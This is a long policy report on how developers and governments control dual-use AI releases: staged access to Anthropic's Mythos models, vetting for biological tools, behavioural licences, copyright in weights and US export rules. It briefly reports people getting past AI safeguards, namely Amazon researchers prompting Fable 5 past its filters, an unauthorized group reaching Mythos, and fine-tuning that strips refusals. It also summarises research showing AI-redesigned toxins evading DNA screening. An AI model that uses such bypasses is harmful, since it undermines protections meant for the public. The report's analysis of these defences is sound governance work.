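A secure environment lets researchers use a model without receiving a copy. NTI suggests one for riskier biological models, with the weights kept on protected machines that block downloads. The protection depends on the size of the model and how much data the operator lets researchers export. If they could export one gigabyte of results a day, smuggling out Kimi K3, at 1,561 GB, would take more than four years. A protein model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it could be smuggled out in six days, and one with 8 million parameters would use only about one-sixtieth of a day's allowance. For small biological models, the operator therefore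 has to inspect exports as well as limit their size.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to make it generally available because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

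The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the organisations behind the most widely used software to find and fix its flaws first.

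The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

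Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table tracks the flaws that the model rated high or critical through to a fix.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers judged real | 1,587 |
| Checkers agreed were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

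The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking, because the maintainers had asked for them directly. If the unchecked flaws hold up as often as the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, which counts flaws of every severity, similarly lists 97 confirmed fixes for 1,596 reports to 281 projects.

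These figures come from early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it also acknowledges that the reports were adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks they fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale.

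Early access therefore helped organisations with staff to act on the findings most. Volunteer maintainers needed time and help more than a longer list of flaws. A leaked list could also help attackers, so for many unfixed flaws Anthropic published only a hash of the details. This lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

It is hard to say how long the head start lasted. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 carried out attacks on Firefox in October, but these don't show that it had caught up with Mythos Preview, because exploiting a flaw after seeing the fix is easier than finding the flaw unaided.

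### From invitations to applications

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and estimates that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic added that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

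A week later Anthropic announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters that passed some risky cyber and biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the company had deliberately made the filters conservative, so they also diverted some legitimate security work. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but it seems to have settled for strong but imprecise ones at first.

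Project members could move to Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The American government's export-control order then suspended access to both models. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

In August Anthropic began offering more people the results of Claude Mythos 5's work without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product in which the model examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't prompt the model through the product, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This arrangement suits routine repairs better than research, where people need to ask questions that the product's designers did not anticipate.

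Security teams that need the model itself can now apply for access to it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
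| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | Authorised tests of power grids or interbank transfers | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For the upper two tiers, they must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the American government, and can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

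Some of the conditions deal with weaknesses that attackers have already used, such as stolen API keys. Defense Access currently requires customers to replace their keys every seven days, and from 15 December it will ban long-lived keys. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, unless they already have an exemption. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own storage, so that a hospital or bank would not have to hand them over.

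According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current restricted model and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetting used to determine who could use the model at all, but for cyber work it now mostly determines which safeguards apply to a user's requests. Anthropic can vary the safeguards this way only because it hosts both versions.

### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines proposes a similar sequence for models whose weights might eventually become public. A release could begin with API access for a limited group, widen to monitored access for everyone, and later make the weights downloadable. Before the weights are released, hosted fine-tuning would let vetted defenders build tools such as classifiers that detect harmful requests. Monitoring public use would show the company what kinds of misuse to prepare for before it removes the controls. At each stage,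 the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

The company has not defined that evidence. The open questions in its account include what should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

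Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model's weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, but current tests may not be able to demonstrate it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, developers who rely on these tests must either wait indefinitely for proof of safety or move to the next stage when the tests find no danger, which will sometimes be too early.

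Project Glasswing suggests measuring readiness by the share of known flaws that maintainers have fixed, which doesn't depend on testing the model. By that measure, open-source software was far from ready in May. Anthropic had instead made general release depend on its own safeguards. This was reasonable for a hosted model, whose safeguards stay in place, but would not be enough for a downloadable one.

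### Vetting users of biological tools

NTI's January 2026 framework, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. It sets separate conditions for who should get the full model and who should get access through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
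| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

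Keeping the model behind an API, where the host can monitor requests, lowers the conditions by one level. Carter and Butchello also expect APIs to reach more scientists than downloads do.

To qualify as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person must pass an automated check of an email address or telephone number and show some affiliation, such as an institutional address. To establish that the person has a reason for access, the host confirms their identity by a call or an official document, then looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, the host checks grant documents or asks a colleague who knows the plans. NTI modelled these checks on those of companies that make DNA to order. Those companies go further for dangerous sequences and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

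Such checks favour people at well-known, well-funded institutions. NTI's interviewees worried particularly about researchers in poorer countries and at newer organisations, and one wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to evaluate the information. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) would rely on institutions even more. In *Know Your Scientist*, they propose three tiers of checks modelled on banks' rules against money laundering, beginning with research institutions that vouch for their own staff. They argue that filtering requests works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new molecule will do. If so, checking who the user is matters more than checking the request, but a competent scientist without an institution has nobody to vouch for them.

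### Microsoft's study of disguised toxins

A Microsoft release of restricted data and code has tested some of these ideas. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for sequences that encode toxins or parts of pathogens. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI programs to redesign proteins of concern so that the sequences changed but the proteins might still work. Screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

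Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project that began in late 2023. For ten months the researchers worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop tests and improve the screening. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

The researchers also had to decide how to release their data and code, which could help someone else evade screening. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. The team divided the material into tiers, ranging from low-risk summaries to the software itself, and chose the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to manage access. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement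 that includes non-disclosure terms.

IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. Without such funding, a restricted archive can easily outlast the grant that pays its staff.

Microsoft gives no figures for applications, approvals or refusals, so it is hard to judge how strict or how quick the committee is. Users who receive the data could break the agreement without IBBIS finding out. The restriction delays a skilled attacker less than it does a novice, because the design programs are open source. According to *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a follow-up study, the flaw's severity remained uncertain because Wittmann and colleagues had not made any of the proteins in a laboratory.

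### Why academics may not bother

University laboratories, which develop many biological models, usually can't fund two years of work and an endowment as Microsoft could. NTI describes a small international organisation that had a very similar collection of disguised sequences and expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to need lawyers for its user agreements and export rules. Hosting adds computing costs for as long as the service runs, and laboratories with high staff turnover may have nobody left to check applications.

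Academics also have little to gain from the effort. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to count open-source software at all, and most still would not treat a managed release as a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders also require open data, and several of NTI's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back.

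Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. If other journals followed, researchers would not lose a publication by releasing their work carefully. NTI wants funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly. That would remove much of the expense, though promotion committees would still have to change what they reward.

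### Leaks and slow approvals

Limiting access to approved organisations does not always keep everyone else out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat got into Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

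The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group had reached the service but, as far as anyone has reported, had not copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But the power to end access is of little use until the provider notices the unauthorized users, and about two weeks after the announcement the group reportedly still had access and had been using the model all along, though not for attacks.

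Careful vetting takes time, which makes early access less useful. Biologists who ask to use restricted keywords or sequences through Biohub's *Request for Research Access* page may wait up to 30 days for a review. If a head start lasts six months, a month's wait uses up a sixth of it. Staff shortages can lengthen the wait. In June, PhysioNet warned applicants for its medical data to expect significant delays after changes in the research group that runs it (*Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026).

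Tiers can reduce the waiting. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days, and while applicants for a higher tier wait, it gives them access to any lower tier they qualify for. This helps a team whose urgent work is defensive, but a testing firm that has to write exploits must still wait for the slower review.

### Favouritism and the pressure to open fully

Vetted access also lets a company decide which customers gain an advantage over their competitors. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI vets security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Both companies were considering selling shares to the public, and limiting access let them make money from abilities they considered too risky for general sale. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company chose a partner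 for its importance to public safety or its value as a customer.

Published criteria partly address this complaint. Anthropic now lists the evidence it wants, accepts independent researchers for its lowest tier, and gives small testing firms an alternative to the usual accreditations. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. But the company still judges the applications. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for large security projects like this. IBBIS already plays that role for Microsoft's data, on a much smaller scale.

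An independent body would have to earn applicants' trust too. NTI's interviewees doubted that some foreign scientists would use a platform run by the American government. One interviewee thought researchers might withhold their identities for fear that their interests would expose them to intimidation or funding cuts.

Another worry is that staging only postpones a full release that the developer has already decided on. GPT-2's stages did end in full release. Thinking Machines replies that its stages are not a fixed sequence and need not end with open weights, but outsiders cannot hold it to that until it defines what evidence would make it stop. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it widened access to Mythos-class models four times between June and October without publishing the weights.

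A rival may publish equally capable weights before a staged release is complete, which would end the developer's control over access to those capabilities. Thinking Machines acknowledges this time pressure when it says that stages must move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Fixes that defenders have already installed remain useful after a rival's release, so there is reason to use the early stages to repair flaws as well as to find more of them.

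## Licences and terms of use

Most developers also set written conditions on what people may do with a release. Some of these are copyright licences, which give permission to copy a work on certain terms. Others are contracts, in which the recipient promises to do or avoid something. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas copyright also binds people who have never dealt with the owner. Much of the dispute over licences for model weights is about whether they can rely on copyright or only on contract.

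### Conditions on papers, code and data

| Surface | Usual condition | Whom it reaches | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Copyright licence, sometimes with a publisher's contract | Anyone who copies the text; the contract reaches only subscribers | Copyright claim, or loss of the subscription |
| Code | Open-source licence | Anyone who copies the code | Copyright claim or takedown notice |
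| Dataset | Data-use agreement | The person or institution that signed | End of access, a demand to delete copies, or a claim for breach |
| Weights | Open-source or behavioural licence | Those who accepted it; other copiers only if copyright applies | Claim for breach, and perhaps a copyright claim |
| Hosted access | Account terms | The account holder | Closing the account, or a claim for breach |

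Copyright in a paper doesn't cover its method, but publishers can add restrictions in their contracts with libraries. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, But Fair Use Prevails*, some publishers have sent customers addenda that ban AI uses. American copyright is subject to a list of statutory exceptions, as *Contractual Override* (2025) notes, so such a ban may cover copying that the law would otherwise allow, but the ban would do little to stop someone misusing the science.

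Licences for code have firmer legal support. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 decision in which an American appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as enforceable copyright conditions. Someone who breaks such a condition loses permission to copy the code and can face an infringement claim. But the most common licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the licence text and the credits. The open-source tradition also includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids building weapons is not open source in that sense.

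A data-use agreement is a contract between the data holder and a named recipient. It typically states the permitted purpose, who may see the files, how to protect them and when to delete them. Such agreements govern access to controlled genetic records and Microsoft's disguised toxin sequences. A university that wants more data later has a strong reason to comply. But if a recipient leaks the files, the agreement doesn't bind the people who obtain them, and the holder may have no property right to enforce against them either. Henderson and Lemley point out that the United States has no general right in databases, and that copyright in a compilation covers only a creative selection or arrangement, not the underlying facts.

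### Behavioural licences

A behavioural licence lets people copy and change a model but forbids certain uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, which developers have used for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. Meta's Llama models have a custom licence with a separate acceptable use policy. These documents commonly ban harassment, impersonation and illegal activity, and they often ban using a model for medical or legal advice without supervision.

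*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 of them had a licence. Of these, 12.1% (roughly 79,000) had a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

The researchers also ran a website where people could assemble a behavioural licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. In 14 months people made 308 licences with it, nearly half of which restricted source code. Users often chose clauses about disinformation, and less often clauses about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues think people saw physical harm from a generative model as less likely, not less serious.

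Some developers have since dropped behavioural clauses. DeepSeek used them for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a brief usage policy that requires users to obey the law. Moonshot released Kimi K2, also in 2025, under the MIT licence with one added requirement, that very large commercial products display the model's name. Stability AI switched its image generator from a behavioural licence to an open-source one and then back again. McDuff and colleagues attribute such switching partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

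### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's policy for Llama prohibits military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

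Meta had no practical way to act on that statement. The researchers had the weights, so Meta had no account to close, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have been unlikely to stop the work. The researchers may never have agreed to any terms, since the first LLaMA had leaked. Reuters learned of the project because they had published a paper about it, and people hiding a forbidden use would not publish one.

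Days later Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. The ban had therefore mattered to organisations that wanted Meta's permission, and Meta could lift it for them. The case provides less evidence about military harm, because 100,000 records is a small training set and the published account doesn't show that the chatbot was useful in the field.

### Whether copyright covers weights

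If copyright protected a model's weights, a licence could work as it does for code, and Meta could sue a stranger who copied the file in breach of the terms. Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law is unlikely to protect weights.

Model weights may not qualify for copyright in the United States, for two reasons. First, copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person prompting an AI system to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and refuses to treat that person as the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, where the engineers' control over any particular weight is at least as indirect. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a weight is arguably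 just one step in a calculation.

The best counterargument is that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code even though no person can easily read it and a program produced it automatically, and copying a weight file is just as literal as copying object code. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any human text. That difference is real, but a court might still decide that enough human judgement goes into a training run to protect the weights.

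Two other ways of using copyright to enforce a licence on model weights look no stronger. A developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data, but it rarely owns that data, and it would have to argue that a model contains copies of what it learned from, which AI companies are denying in lawsuits brought by authors and publishers. A developer could instead rely on copyright in the inference code, but users can easily run the weights with someone else's software.

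Other American lawyers agree. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says trained weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright or, as bare numbers, for a patent. According to a blog post by Ham, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026, leaving in place a ruling that an author must be human. But the case concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made alone, so it doesn't settle how much human direction copyright requires.

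A developer might have a legal claim over its model's weights in the EU that it lacks in the United States. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) also finds copyright a poor fit for weights, but raises the possibility that the EU's separate database right covers them. That right protects a substantial investment in collecting or checking data and doesn't require an author's creativity.

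### How far a contract reaches

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on users agreeing to its terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button. They are less consistent about enforcing terms presented in a notice beside a sign-in button, and often refuse to enforce terms that are only linked from a site. Meta and Stability AI require users to click to accept their terms before downloading models from their official pages. But people re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has made no agreement with the original developer.

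Terms against distillation have the same gap. In the versions Henderson and Lemley examined, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Llama 2's licence forbade using its output to improve any other language model. Meta lifted that ban in Llama 3.1, requiring instead that the resulting model's name begin with "Llama". Such terms can bind a company that opens an account, but they are much weaker against one that buys recorded conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

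Even a valid contract may fail because of pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts come under state law, and a contract that controls the copying of uncopyrighted material can look like a private substitute for copyright. American courts disagree about when this makes a term unenforceable:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a term that banned commercial use of a database.
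- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a website's attempt to enforce a ban on copying material it did not own.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a social network could not use its terms to stop a company collecting and selling public posts. The judge distinguished mass terms of this kind from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties.

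Henderson and Lemley expect anti-distillation terms to be the least likely to be upheld, because they suppress competition and restrict the copying of text that the developer doesn't own and usually assigns to the user. A ban on using a model to impersonate people or write malicious code is more likely to be upheld, because its purpose is to prevent harm, which a court could see as separate from copying. The terms that matter most for dual-use research are therefore legally stronger than those that protect a company's market, although companies have more to gain from enforcing the latter.

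Developers may hesitate to enforce licences or terms of use. AI companies train on text collected from websites, many of which forbid this in their terms. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce such terms would strengthen the websites' case against it. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued anyone for breaking a responsible-use term, despite plenty of evidence of misuse. The San Francisco City Attorney, however, had sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

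People who defend behavioural licences would instead attribute the lack of lawsuits to the difficulty of detecting breaches. McDuff and colleagues see this as the main obstacle, because a developer can't sue over a breach it never discovers, and smaller teams have almost no means of looking for one. They want better model fingerprinting and ways for the public to report violations. Contracts can also matter a lot between businesses that negotiate with each other. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, treats them as a workaround through which companies decide who benefits from what an AI system learns in use. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable against people who agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Their objection is strongest for downloaded weights, where the person a developer most wants to stop has often never agreed to the terms.

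Laws against hacking do little to control how a model is used once its weights are public. The US Supreme Court decided in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break the main federal hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that fine-tuning a model to avoid its guardrails does not illegally circumvent copy protection. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model may therefore be breaching its licence, but is probably not committing either offence.

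### Closing an account instead

A provider of hosted access has a simpler remedy than a lawsuit, because it can suspend a user's account. In January 2024 a developer used OpenAI's model to create a chatbot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI's policies banned political campaigning and impersonation without consent, and the company suspended the developer's account. It did not have to prove in court that its terms were valid, calculate its losses or wait for a judgment.

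A lawsuit can in principle achieve more than closing an account, such as compensation or an order against a company that keeps opening new accounts. But losses are hard to prove when a provider claims no ownership of the output, and a court order has little effect on an anonymous user or one in a country that won't enforce it. Account closure works wherever the user lives. If someone gets back in with a stolen password or key, the provider has a stronger legal claim, because breaking into an account is much closer to what hacking laws prohibit.

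Providers do not enforce all of their terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice, although the providers' terms restricted such use. Some of these answers were probably harmless or helpful. A term that a provider routinely ignores mainly gives the provider a reason to close an account later, at its discretion.

### How often people keep to the terms

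Two audits have measured what happens to licences as people build on one another's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) covers 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. It traces the more popular models into 136,375 GitHub repositories and compares the licence at each step with the one before it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) checks whether projects labelled with the simplest open-source licences include the documents those licences require.

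| Audit | What the researchers checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Model's licence conflicts with its dataset's | 79,667 links | 17.5% |
| 2025 | Application's licence conflicts with its model's | 362,424 links | 35.5% |
| 2026 | Dataset has no full licence text | 1,015 datasets | 96.5% |
| 2026 | Model has no full licence text | 4,077 models | 95.8% |

In the 2025 audit, behavioural terms were especially likely to be dropped. Only 0.4% of applications that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence, and 85% of all licence conflicts between models and applications involved replacing an AI-specific licence with a permissive one.

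The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues required applications to carry over the original terms of AI licences. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were not designed for such licences. Many programs also just name a model and download it from Hugging Face when someone runs them, and it is debatable whether the developer of such a program has redistributed the model and must pass on its terms. The researchers estimated that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests carelessness more than deliberate evasion.

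Most projects in the 2026 audit also failed to meet an easier obligation. Even when a model included its licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice. Jewitt and colleagues warn that a user who relies on a bare "MIT" label may have no valid permission, because ordinary copyright then applies to the work. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, no copyright applies to a model file, so a missing licence leaves its user freer. The warning still applies to code and to datasets that contain copyrighted works.

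Both audits examined licence files in public projects, so they do not measure how often people use models for forbidden purposes. A criminal who generates scams on a private machine publishes no such file. The results do show that people often fail to pass licence terms on to the next user, even when they work in the open.

### What licences still do

Companies with lawyers tend to follow licences, even ones that may not be enforceable, because a lawsuit is expensive even if they win. Machine-learning researchers often take the terms seriously too. Henderson and Lemley mention a report that a prominent researcher resigned from Google over the company's alleged use of data from OpenAI's model for training. A behavioural licence can therefore keep a model out of some commercial products, and it gives employees who object to a project terms they can cite.

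A licence also gives hosting sites a reason to act when a developer complains. After LLaMA leaked, Meta got some copies removed by sending notices, but it stopped as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. A copyright notice depends on a valid copyright, but where the law is unsettled, a host may prefer to remove a file rather than decide the question.

Licences can also divide responsibility. The MIT and Apache licences disclaim warranties and limit the author's liability, so a business that builds a product on a model released under either one takes on much of the risk if the model fails. These clauses don't bind an injured bystander, who never agreed to them.

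Licence restrictions can also hinder honest users. Llama 3.2's policy forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A university may therefore tell its staff not to test those measures, even though attackers ignore the clause. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. That would give developers a reason to write fewer and clearer restrictions.

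Governments have begun to rely on licences despite these weaknesses. California's AI Transparency Act makes a developer revoke the licence of anyone known to have disabled the required labelling of AI-made content. Revocation ends the legal permission to use a model, but a downloaded copy would still run. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, since a statute also binds people who never accepted a developer's terms.

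## How public law treats each form of release

Although laws and government orders bind people who never accepted a licence, they control some forms of release much better than others.

### Publication and the American export rules

The United States controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technical information through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Whether an item covered by these rules needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

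Most public research falls outside the rules. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information and software, the results of fundamental research, university course material and the contents of public patents. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified material as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website. The definition also covers manuscripts, algorithms and datasets that researchers submit to a journal for publication.

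The exclusion depends on whether the material is public and has no general exception for dangerous material, so it favours the least cautious releases. Microsoft's disguised toxin sequences don't seem to meet the definition, because approved users may not pass them on, but they would have met it if Microsoft had posted them for everyone. They might still count as fundamental research, and many exports need no licence anyway. Still, a team that restricts access has to work out whether it needs a licence, which helps explain why the small organisation in NTI's interviews expected to need lawyers.

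Two exceptions let the government keep control of some published files. The first covers certain encryption software. Published encryption source code in electronic form stays under the rules unless it meets further conditions, but the rules don't cover the same code printed in a book. The second exception covers files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Someone with suitable chips can also use model weights immediately, but the August 2026 text of the rules has no exception for them.

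| Form of release | Position under the EAR | Main exception or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Public paper or dataset | Outside | Classified material |
| Public code | Outside | Some encryption software and gun-making files |
| Public weights | Outside, on the usual reading | The definition does not mention weights |
| Data or weights for approved users only | Probably inside | May count as fundamental research |
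| Weights the developer keeps | Inside | A licence may not be necessary |
| Hosted access | Disputed | Using a model may not count as an export |

### The January 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* says the rule did not control weights freely available to the public.

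Open models also affected which closed models the rule covered, so each stronger open release could free some closed models from control. A developer had to compare its closed model with published open-weight models to find out whether it needed a licence. This comparison could be very difficult, according to a commentary in the National Law Review.

BIS (2025) extended the rule to weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. Companies based in certain favoured countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. These provisions could help keep unpublished weights secret, but a developer could still have published its weights, which would then have needed no licence.

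The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. A year later, when the government wanted to restrict two hosted models, it had no working control written for AI models and had to improvise.

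### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 the White House adopted a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing (Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

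On 12 June, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

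Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which it sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies dealing with China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The government did not publish its reasons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

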